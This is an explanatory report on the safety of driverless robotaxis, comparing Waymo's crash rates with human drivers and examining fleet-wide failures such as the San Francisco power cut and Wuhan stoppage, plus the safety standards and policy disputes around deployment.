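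Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the police had some involvement in 16 percent of the crashes that the researchers classed as too minor to report. But the gap between Waymo and human drivers is too wide for such errors to explain. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. It would reach that total only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 other incidents involving its driverless cars.

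According to the descriptions, Waymo's car struck the other party in 11 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers thought it was, or might have been, the main contributor in ten. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit the other vehicle twice and were hit 13 times. Other drivers rear-ended them 40 percent less often per mile than they did human drivers, although with only 13 cases the true rate could be about the same. These figures don't support the suspicion that robotaxis invite such crashes by braking unexpectedly.

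### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports on a much longer record of 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo reports a 94.82 percent reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or 55 fewer crashes. The expected number was therefore about 58 (55 / 0.9482), and three happened. The other rows below use the same calculation.

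| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but with 58 expected, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent, allowing for chance. The count could also be slightly low, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and leaves out a case until it has the report. Even if the real number were ten, the reduction would be 83 percent.

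The expected numbers depend on two corrections. The first is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city, so a national estimate could be wrong for San Francisco or Atlanta. Without this correction, its cars would still show about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than expected. Waymo doesn't correct the counts for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way.

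The second correction is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is then 2.8 per million miles. If a robotaxi does 70 percent of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 4.8. A robotaxi rate of 1.2 is 57 percent below the unadjusted human average but 75 percent below the adjusted one. Waymo makes this adjustment using crash and mileage counts for small squares of the map, and publishes the counts so that others can repeat the calculation.

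Critics sometimes make robotaxis look much worse than they are by counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. When two human drivers collide, both cars' miles are in the total, so both cars belong in the crash count. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, and a robotaxi's rate should be compared with the second figure.

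The 2025 change to the order also leaves a small gap in the injury data. Under the new text, a company need not report a low-damage crash in which another car hits its robotaxi and someone complains of pain but doesn't go to a hospital. This contradicts Waymo's statement that it must report every crash with an alleged injury, though Waymo may report these cases anyway. The gap doesn't affect the figures for airbags or serious injuries.

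### Why San Francisco looks so different

IIHS found 35 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco, its weakest result from a large sample. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, one of its best results. The figures differ partly because the IIHS figure isn't limited to injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a much larger reduction.

| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | IIHS | Waymo |
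|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Difference | 76% lower | 90% lower |

Waymo reports a worse figure for its own cars than Teoh and colleagues do. Waymo counts every alleged injury, whereas Teoh and colleagues usually excluded cases in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. The two analyses also cover different periods. But the main difference is in the rate for human drivers, which is five times higher in Waymo's analysis.

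The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap between Waymo's human rate and the IIHS rate. Without it, Waymo's human rate falls from 6.71 to about 4.6, which is still more than three times the IIHS rate. Geography probably explains most of the rest. The IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter suburbs, while Waymo's driverless cars stayed roughly within the city of San Francisco in those years. Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

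Waymo's choice of area is fairer for this city, and the IIHS figure probably understates the benefit. Waymo's exact figure of 90 percent is less certain, because it depends on a national reporting estimate and a statistical model of local risk. A deliberately harsh comparison, using Waymo's higher count for its own cars and the lower IIHS rate for humans, would still put Waymo's rate 47 percent below the human rate.

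### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead of relying on police reports. A liability claim is a demand for payment from the party the claimant holds responsible for a crash. These claims come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, because a driver who runs into a stopped robotaxi has little basis for a claim against Waymo.

According to Waymo, the first of these studies covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A later one covered 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. It also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. Those reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come merely from using newer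 cars.

Claims are an imperfect measure too, because they can take a long time to settle, some injured people never file one, and outsiders can't easily get the records. The claims study also covers some of the same driving as the crash analyses, so the two aren't fully independent. It is still a useful check because a mistake in estimating how many crashes go unreported to the police would not affect its results.

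### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote or helped write much of this research, and the company benefits from the result. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data. IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion, though it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. The mileage would have to be badly wrong to change the result, because 64 crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven fewer than 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

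Another objection is that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat that average without being as safe as a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate, but the second is hard to make from crash data because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The same lack of mileage data prevents a good comparison with taxi drivers. Neither analysis adjusts for time of day, which may make Waymo's record look worse. Crashes are more frequent late at night, and 41 percent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers.

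Robotaxis also have an advantage in injury statistics because many carry nobody. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. If those crashes had led to injuries as often as the ones with occupied cars, the injury rate would have been roughly 40 percent higher, and the reduction would have been about 74 percent instead of 81. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries.

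Empty driving also reduces the safety benefit per trip, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California have no passenger, whereas personal cars rarely travel empty. If Waymo's cars have 18 percent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, they have about 35 percent as many for each mile they carry a passenger. Switching from driving to Waymo therefore reduces injury crashes by about 65 percent, not 82, and switching from the train to Waymo may increase them.

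None of the crash-rate comparisons covers freeways, where higher speeds make a mistake more likely to be fatal. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behavior that doesn't end in a collision, such as driving into closed freeway lanes or blocking a fire engine.

### Deaths

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. All three crashes began with another driver or rider. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and a second vehicle then struck the rider. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a third case, in Dallas in August 2026.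 Police said a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars had covered by June 2026. If the first two deaths were the only ones in that period, Waymo had a third of the expected number. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The zero-event formula no longer applies because there have been deaths.

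Waymo agrees that its cars have not driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It offers indirect evidence from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who had started the crash, the software avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 percent. The simulations make a large reduction in deaths plausible, but they test the software only on crashes that people caused, so they can't show whether it would make fatal mistakes that a person would not.

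### Other operators

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, because their sensors and software differ. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. It took them off the road in October 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to police, but they could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage. They judged Cruise's car a likely or possible main contributor in 22 percent of these crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

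Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten such crashes through 2024. The researchers classed none of them as driverless, so they provide little evidence of how its cars perform without a driver. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage.

Tesla began driverless rides in 2025, after the IIHS study period. It has to report its robotaxis' crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can count them and see how severe they were. But outsiders don't know how many miles the robotaxis have driven, so they can't calculate a crash rate. Full Self-Driving in private cars is even harder to assess. Manufacturers of Level 2 systems have to report only the more serious crashes, and NHTSA warns that manufacturers may not learn of a crash unless the owner tells them. Any crash rate would also reflect both the software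 and the person supervising it.

The American order applies only to crashes on American roads, so it doesn't cover the fleets that Baidu and Pony AI run in China. Baidu publishes ride totals, but these don't include miles driven or crashes.

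## What new failures appear when a whole fleet runs the same software?

The cars in a driverless fleet share software, maps, phone networks and support staff, so a single fault or outside event can stop many of them at once. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and July 2026, and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026. The stopped cars blocked traffic and, in San Francisco, held up fire crews, an ambulance and city buses. Crash rates don't measure this risk because they are calculated by counting each crash separately.

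### Rare events and shared causes

In spring 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles occurs about every two and a half weeks. At ten times the mileage, it would occur about every 42 hours. A fleet operator therefore can't ignore a situation that an individual driver reasonably can, since someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 830 years.

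Companies often call such situations "edge cases". The term can mislead, because some are unusual only for an individual driver. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4000 Cars on the Road* quotes a July letter in which a federal regulator objected that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme".

The larger problem as a fleet grows is common-cause failure, in which one fault or outside event makes many units fail together. Growth alone doesn't make any single mile more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 cars in a fleet stop during a year and each needs a crew to move it. The operator has 20 crews, and each takes half an hour per car.

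| | 1,000 stoppages spread over a year | 1,000 stoppages in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average | 0.11 per hour | 0.11 per hour |
| Average time until a crew clears the car | 30 minutes | About 12 hours |
| Time to clear the last car | 30 minutes | About 25 hours |
| Total time that cars block the road | 500 hours | About 12,000 hours |

The yearly average is the same in both cases, but the cars block the road for about 24 times as long in the second. The actual blockage would be even longer, because the crews would have to drive through the traffic jam.

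The link between cars doesn't have to be strong to matter. Suppose each of N cars has a chance p of being stopped at a given moment, and the correlation between any two cars is ρ. The expected number of stopped cars is Np whatever the correlation, but the variance is

Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For Waymo's 4,488 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 between the failures of any two cars makes the variance in the number of failures about 46 times as large as it would be if the cars failed independently. Copies of one program are likely to respond to the same scene in the same way. Human drivers also face shared causes of failure, such as a power cut that darkens the traffic lights, but some creep through the intersection and others turn around.

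### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote worker before going. Waymo had introduced this precaution when its fleet was small, and it had worked in smaller outages. At about 5 p.m. the requests overwhelmed the remote staff, and some cars sat waiting at intersections.

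Waymo (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, reports that 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of a stop that needs outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

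According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars. Each car stopped almost twice on average.

Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of its service the next day, but the suspension didn't immediately clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. The busiest period was from 6 to 8 p.m., after the suspension began. In seven of the incidents, Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

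The power cut affected Waymo's depots as well as the traffic lights. The company had begun calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. A backup plan that depends on sending cars to a depot can therefore fail because of the same event that made it necessary.

Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" on the evening of the outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). But Waymo had told the state commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its current rulemaking. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed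 traffic.

### The Presidio gridlock

The blackout fix did little to help on July 4, 2026, when heavy traffic after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge trapped Waymos in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some ran out of charge while they idled, and tow trucks had to remove them. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that workers needed several hours to clear the cars.

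Nobody has published a firm count of the Waymo cars affected by the July 4 gridlock in San Francisco. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) puts the number at around a dozen, while *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports dozens. *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (KQED, 2026) describes more than 30 in the event's only parking area. Waymo referred to "several" vehicles and did not say how many had run out of charge.

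It is also unclear how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Uber, which competes with Waymo in San Francisco, blamed it for the traffic. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports Uber's evidence that 66 percent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 p.m. That figure shows how bad the traffic was but doesn't establish who caused it. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". The stalled Waymos clearly made the jam worse, but traffic would have been heavy without them.

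Many people nearby lost phone service. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 that a car without a connection can't get help. He added that there aren't enough remote assistants to free 100 stuck cars at once. This could plausibly explain some of the stoppages, though Waymo attributed them to congestion.

*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies "prove it before you deploy it" for major events. Waymo replied that it had successfully served World Cup games, the Super Bowl and the NBA All-Star Weekend. It promised to apply what it learned but named no specific change in its statement. Its record at other events is relevant, but it doesn't show that the cars can cope when the roads are jammed and phone service fails.

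### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan. The problem seems to have started inside the robotaxi system. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). Some cars had stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026).

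Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, GDN Online reports. Others were stranded for hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed other vehicles running into stopped cars.

After Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, police blamed a suspected "system failure" and continued to investigate. That could mean a software bug, a server fault or a lost connection, each of which needs a different repair. An Apollo Go customer service worker told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction and asked for a vehicle number (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). The Chinese government suspended new Level 4 licenses and barred companies from expanding, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends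 Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The police and press accounts from the following days do not identify a technical fix.

### Fire and ambulance crews

San Francisco's fire department recorded three cases of Waymos obstructing emergency responders during the December power cut. The first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to make room for other units. Later, a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire near Grant Avenue, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit on its way there.

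During the Grant Avenue fire, the city sent robotaxi companies two electronic messages telling them to keep cars out of the area. A dispatcher also called Waymo's hotline for first responders and was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message. That afternoon and evening, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Meanwhile, the emergency center was receiving about 40 percent more 911 calls than on an average day.

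Three obstructions are a small share of the 801 calls the fire department received in those 24 hours. SFMTA warns that its records are incomplete because staff put the emergency ahead of paperwork. It also reports that dispatchers called the hotline five times in June 2025 without an effective response, so Waymo had six months' warning that the hotline could fail when the city needed it.

A line of identical cars can make an obstruction worse. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first car doesn't know what to do, the others behind it "turn into paperweights". A firefighter who moves one car may find another behind it.

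### Why stopping can be dangerous

A car that can't continue safely is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Stopping is often the best choice for one faulty car on a quiet street. But if the car stops in a live lane, another vehicle may hit it from behind, and passengers may have to walk through traffic to get away. If many cars stop, they can also block one another and the crews sent to collect them.

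The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car may belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for help in a way a human driver would not. On this view, a system that needs a person to rescue it from the road isn't handling its own fallback. Smith also criticizes treating each car as independent, because workers may have to free particular cars first to clear a jam.

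Crash statistics miss most of this. If another vehicle hits a stopped robotaxi, the crash may appear in the data, but the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late does not. A company could even improve its crash rate by making its cars stop whenever they are uncertain, which would delay everyone else more. Waymo's cars can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still create a new problem for emergency services. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation reached a similar conclusion.

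California collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims its regular reports are confidential. It released the totals for the power cut voluntarily, after first withholding them. San Francisco still can't see how long each stop lasted or whether it was near a fire station. Those details would let officials measure how long roads were blocked and how much time emergency vehicles lost, which matter more here than the number of stops.

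### Faulty updates and cyberattacks

A software update can repair thousands of cars overnight or spread a fault to them just as quickly. The best-documented robotaxi case is a repair that didn't work. On November 6, 2026, Waymo changed its software to keep cars out of closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

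Shared software has caused worse failures in other industries. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to all its customers at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupting airlines and hospitals.

In September 2022, attackers placed false orders that sent dozens of Yandex taxis to the same part of Moscow, causing a traffic jam. The taxis had human drivers and the attackers did not control the cars, but a driverless fleet that accepted such orders could create a similar jam.

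Researchers have demonstrated more serious weaknesses in ordinary cars. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over a cellular network and disabled its transmission on a highway. Many other cars shared the vulnerable software, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

A hostile takeover of an entire driverless fleet remains hypothetical. The update system would be an especially dangerous target because it can change the software in every car. Taking over remote assistance would give an attacker less power if the cars can reject bad advice. Operators can require each car to check a digital signature before installing an update, and require several employees to approve each release, but these checks slow urgent repairs. An operator that discovered an attack might have to stop every car immediately, which could cause the same kind of gridlock as in Wuhan.

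### Ways to limit the damage

An operator can reduce the risk from a faulty update by sending it to a few cars first. Waymo's 4,488 cars drive about 6 million miles a week, so a week's trial on 1 percent of the fleet, or 45 cars, would cover about 60,000 miles. If the update causes a fault once in 100,000 miles on average, that trial has a 55 percent chance of missing it. The same update would cause about 60 faults a week across the whole fleet. A longer trial would catch more faults, but it would also delay any safety fixes in the update for the other cars. Even a month's trial would probably miss a fault that appears only during a citywide power cut.

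Different fallbacks help only if they don't depend on the same thing. A second cellular provider may keep a car connected when the first one fails, but a power cut or a crowd could overload both, so a car also needs a way to leave the road without any connection. Letting cars act alone more often could lead to more mistakes, because the remote worker's confirmation was there to prevent them. Waymo's blackout fix makes jams less likely by removing some of those checks, so the company needs to show that its cars don't make more mistakes at dark intersections.

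Fleet caps limit how many cars can fail at once. San Francisco's agencies asked the state to reconsider its approval of Waymo's commercial service, partly because the approval set no limit on fleet size. After the power cut, SFMTA argued that systemic risk grows with the number of vehicles.

A cap could also lead to more crashes. Based on Waymo's injury figures, and allowing for the miles its cars drive empty in California, cutting a million robotaxi miles would cause about 1.3 more injury crashes if the passengers drove themselves instead. A temporary limit during a major event would add fewer crashes. Mandelman has suggested barring Waymos from city streets at such times, but that can't help in an unexpected blackout.

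Geofences are digital boundaries that cars must not cross. A California law, AB 1777, provides for them at emergency scenes, and Waymo supports a federal bill that would let officials set them nationwide. A geofence can keep more cars from approaching a fire, but the operator still has to remove those already inside. Closing a large area may also push robotaxis onto the streets that ambulances are using. Officials need a secure system for setting geofences, because anyone able to send false ones could close a neighborhood to robotaxis or trap a fleet.

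Energy reserves would help with jams like the one in the Presidio. Suppose a stationary car uses 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. In three hours it would use 9 kilowatt-hours, a tenth of a 90 kilowatt-hour battery. The operator could keep that much in reserve, plus enough to reach a working charger, but each car would then charge more often and carry fewer passengers.

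San Francisco also wants companies to write emergency plans scaled to their fleets and test them with city agencies in tabletop and road exercises. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders by December 2025 and now has incident managers on duty around the clock. Training a firefighter to move a car is useful, but it doesn't test whether anyone answers the hotline when dozens of cars are stuck. A realistic drill would include a power cut, failed phone service and a jammed hotline. It would also take firefighters and dispatchers away from other work. Smith argues that first responders already subsidize robotaxi companies in this way, so a city could reasonably ask the operator to pay for the drill.

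## How safe is safe enough, and who decides?

There is no agreed standard for how safe a driverless car must be before release. Four are in use or under discussion, and a system that passes one can fail another. Some objections to driverless cars have little to do with safety. In Washington, D.C., a bill to allow robotaxis failed in November 2026 after months of argument over crashes, jobs, traffic and access for disabled people.

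### Four standards

Imagine a city where 100 people die in traffic each year. An automated driving system takes over all the driving and halves the number of deaths, but it passes bicycles too closely, so more cyclists die than before.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | New system |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 70 | 28 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 8 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

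The most permissive standard is that the system must be safer than the average human driver. This system passes easily, with 50 deaths compared with 100 for human drivers. But the human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, and cyclist deaths rise by 40 percent even though total deaths fall.

British law sets a higher standard, that of a "careful and competent" human driver. If everyone in the city drove that well, deaths might fall to 45, and the new system would fail on the number of deaths alone. It would also fail on its conduct, because a careful driver leaves room when passing a bicycle. Crash records don't separate out careful drivers, so assessors have to judge how the system behaves in particular situations.

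A third standard, from British workplace safety law, requires a company to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. It has to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. Suppose the cars could wait behind each cyclist until there was room to pass. This would prevent six deaths a year and cost passengers $20 million in lost time. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the benefit is about $78 million. The system therefore fails the standard until the developer makes the change, even though it has already halved deaths. If the only remedy were a new sensor costing $2 billion a year, the system could pass with 14 cyclists still dying.

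The system fails the strictest standard, that no group may be made worse off, because a cyclist who never rides in a car would bear extra risk for other people's benefit. But if the city keeps the system off the road while the developer fixes the problem, 50 more people die each year than if it had allowed it. The result also depends on how officials define the groups. With enough small groups, almost any new system will seem to harm one of them. Even if the risk to cyclists had not changed, a city that averages ten cyclist deaths a year would have 14 or more in about one year in seven by chance.

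A regulator could avoid some of this conflict by first allowing the system only on roads with few cyclists. The conflict is also hypothetical, and Waymo's published figures show fewer injuries to cyclists as well as to everyone else.

### The case for early release

In *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing autonomous cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer. They modeled the deaths each year from human driving and from autonomous driving in 500 scenarios, which vary how the cars enter the market, how quickly people adopt them and how they improve.

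Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios over the short term and in every scenario over the long term, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

A much simpler model shows where such a result comes from. Suppose 40,000 Americans would die each year if people did all the driving. After release, autonomous cars take over another 2 percent of driving each year. They are 10 percent safer than people in the first year, 20 percent safer in the second, and so on up to 90 percent. The lives saved each year are

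40,000 × share of driving × safety improvement

| Policy | Lives saved over 15 years |
|---|---|
| Release at 10 percent safer, then improve every year | 77,000 |
| Wait until the cars are 90 percent safer, in year 9 | 20,000 |
| Release at 10 percent safer, never improve | 9,600 |
| Release at 10 percent safer, but a ban covers years 4 to 9 | 16,000 |

Early release saves far more lives in the first row, mostly because the cars come into use sooner. They save only about 16,000 lives in the eight years before they become 90 percent safer, but by then they already do 16 percent of all driving.

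The third row shows how much depends on improvement after release. Kalra and Groves expected cars to improve faster once they were on the road, which is plausible because a larger fleet encounters more unusual situations. But encountering a problem doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed, as Waymo's repeated failures at closed freeway lanes show.

In the last row, a serious failure in the third year leads to a six-year ban. The cars keep improving in tests, but they restart at a 2 percent share, and early release saves fewer lives than waiting. Real setbacks have been narrower so far. Cruise never returned to driverless service after its 2023 crash, but Waymo kept growing. China, however, responded to the Wuhan stoppage with limits on the whole industry.

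Kalra and Groves's comparison also counts only total deaths, so it doesn't show who bears the risk. In the imaginary city, it would count the 50 lives saved each year but not show that four more cyclists would die. The case for early release is therefore strong when a developer keeps improving its cars and quickly corrects harm to any one group, but much weaker if the developer uses a good total to justify leaving a known fault unfixed.

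### Averages and negligent driving

The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that a good average safety record does not excuse negligent driving in a particular case. A person who runs a red light and kills someone is still to blame, even after twenty years of careful driving. Koopman wants the same rule for computer drivers. If a person would have been negligent to drive that way, the company should be held responsible, however many crashes its other cars avoided.

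Supporters of early release reply that delay also leads to deaths. If a regulator suspends a fleet that is safer than the average driver after one bad crash, some of its passengers will drive themselves, and a few more people will die in ordinary collisions. Nobody can name those people in advance, so they attract less attention than the victim of a robotaxi crash.

Both arguments can be right, because a regulator can keep a fleet running and still make the company pay for a negligent crash and fix what caused it. The regulator can also withdraw permission only where the fault occurs, as California did in November when it barred robotaxis from freeways but not from city streets, where Waymo's crash record is good.

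### What the public will accept

Most Americans remain wary of driverless cars. In a survey by the motoring organization AAA in early 2025, only 13 percent of drivers said they would trust riding in one, and about six in ten said they would be afraid to. Support is much higher among people who can't drive. The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) cites its own research, in which 74 percent of blind and low-vision people considered the development of autonomous vehicles important, compared with 41 percent of sighted people.

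People tend to demand more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers. In a 2019 study, Peng Liu and colleagues asked people in China what level of risk they would accept from each. Their answers implied that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. In 2021, Azim Shariff and colleagues suggested that one reason is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only safer than the average driver seems less safe than their own driving.

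That belief is often mistaken, but there are better reasons to expect more of a fleet. One fault can affect thousands of cars at once, and the people around them never chose the risk. Surveys are an imperfect guide to behavior, because people who say they would be afraid may change their minds after a ride.

### The dispute in Washington, D.C.

Washington, D.C. allows companies to test autonomous cars only with an operator on board. In May 2026, Charles Allen, who chairs the city council's transportation committee, introduced a bill to allow driverless testing and, later, paid rides. The bill would have capped each company at 200 cars, banned paid rides until 2028 and charged $5 million for a permit, according to Fischer and Reinstein's *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (2026). After a ten-hour hearing in July, Allen cut the fees and added protections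 for workers. According to Bash's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (2026), the bill failed in a committee vote on November 12, two days after Allen presented the new version.

Allen argued mainly from safety, telling the hearing that if the cars can save lives, "we owe it to our residents to explore that option fully" (Velazquez, 2026). The Institute for Progress' *Testimony* supported the bill on the same grounds, citing Waymo's crash record and the city's failure to reduce traffic deaths since 2015. The think tank also argued that robotaxis would barely affect congestion, because even 2,400 would be less than 0.5 percent of the cars in the city at midday.

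These two arguments conflict. If the city has 50 traffic deaths a year and robotaxis replace 0.5 percent of its driving with trips that are 80 percent safer, they would prevent about one death every five years. A fleet too small to affect traffic would also not save many lives, so the safety case depends on later growth. Allen's revised bill made that growth harder by capping the citywide fleet at 800 cars and requiring a new law to raise the limit.

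The bill also dealt with who would approve the cars. The city's transportation department had published a review of other places' rules in April but made no recommendations (DDOT, 2026). Supporters of deployment complained about years of delay. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that under the revised bill, an application would succeed automatically if the department missed its deadline. That would prevent officials from blocking a company by doing nothing, but it could let cars onto the streets without anyone having judged them safe enough.

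The labor objection concerns jobs, so it would remain even if the cars never crashed. Teamsters (2026) called on the council to reject the bill, and the union's local president told Velazquez that a couple of thousand workers, including UPS delivery drivers, could lose hours or jobs to autonomous vehicles. The machinists' union took a softer line, with IAM Union (2026) opposing the bill "as written" and asking for stronger protections. *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026) reported that Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, called rushing the legislation "irresponsible" because of expected job losses from AI.

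Some evidence supports the drivers' fears. Velazquez cites figures from the data company Gridwise showing that Uber and Lyft trips fell 9.7 percent in Los Angeles during 2025, compared with 2.6 percent nationally. Other changes in the city may explain part of that gap. Uber told the council that one robotaxi displaces about four human drivers, according to Ride AI. Uber has a commercial interest in that claim, but if it is right, 800 robotaxis would displace 3,200 drivers, about 9 percent of the city's roughly 35,000 gig workers. Axios' *D.C. holds first hearing on legalizing Waymo and robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo promised hundreds of jobs at two new service centers. Those jobs would replace only a fraction of the work those drivers would lose.

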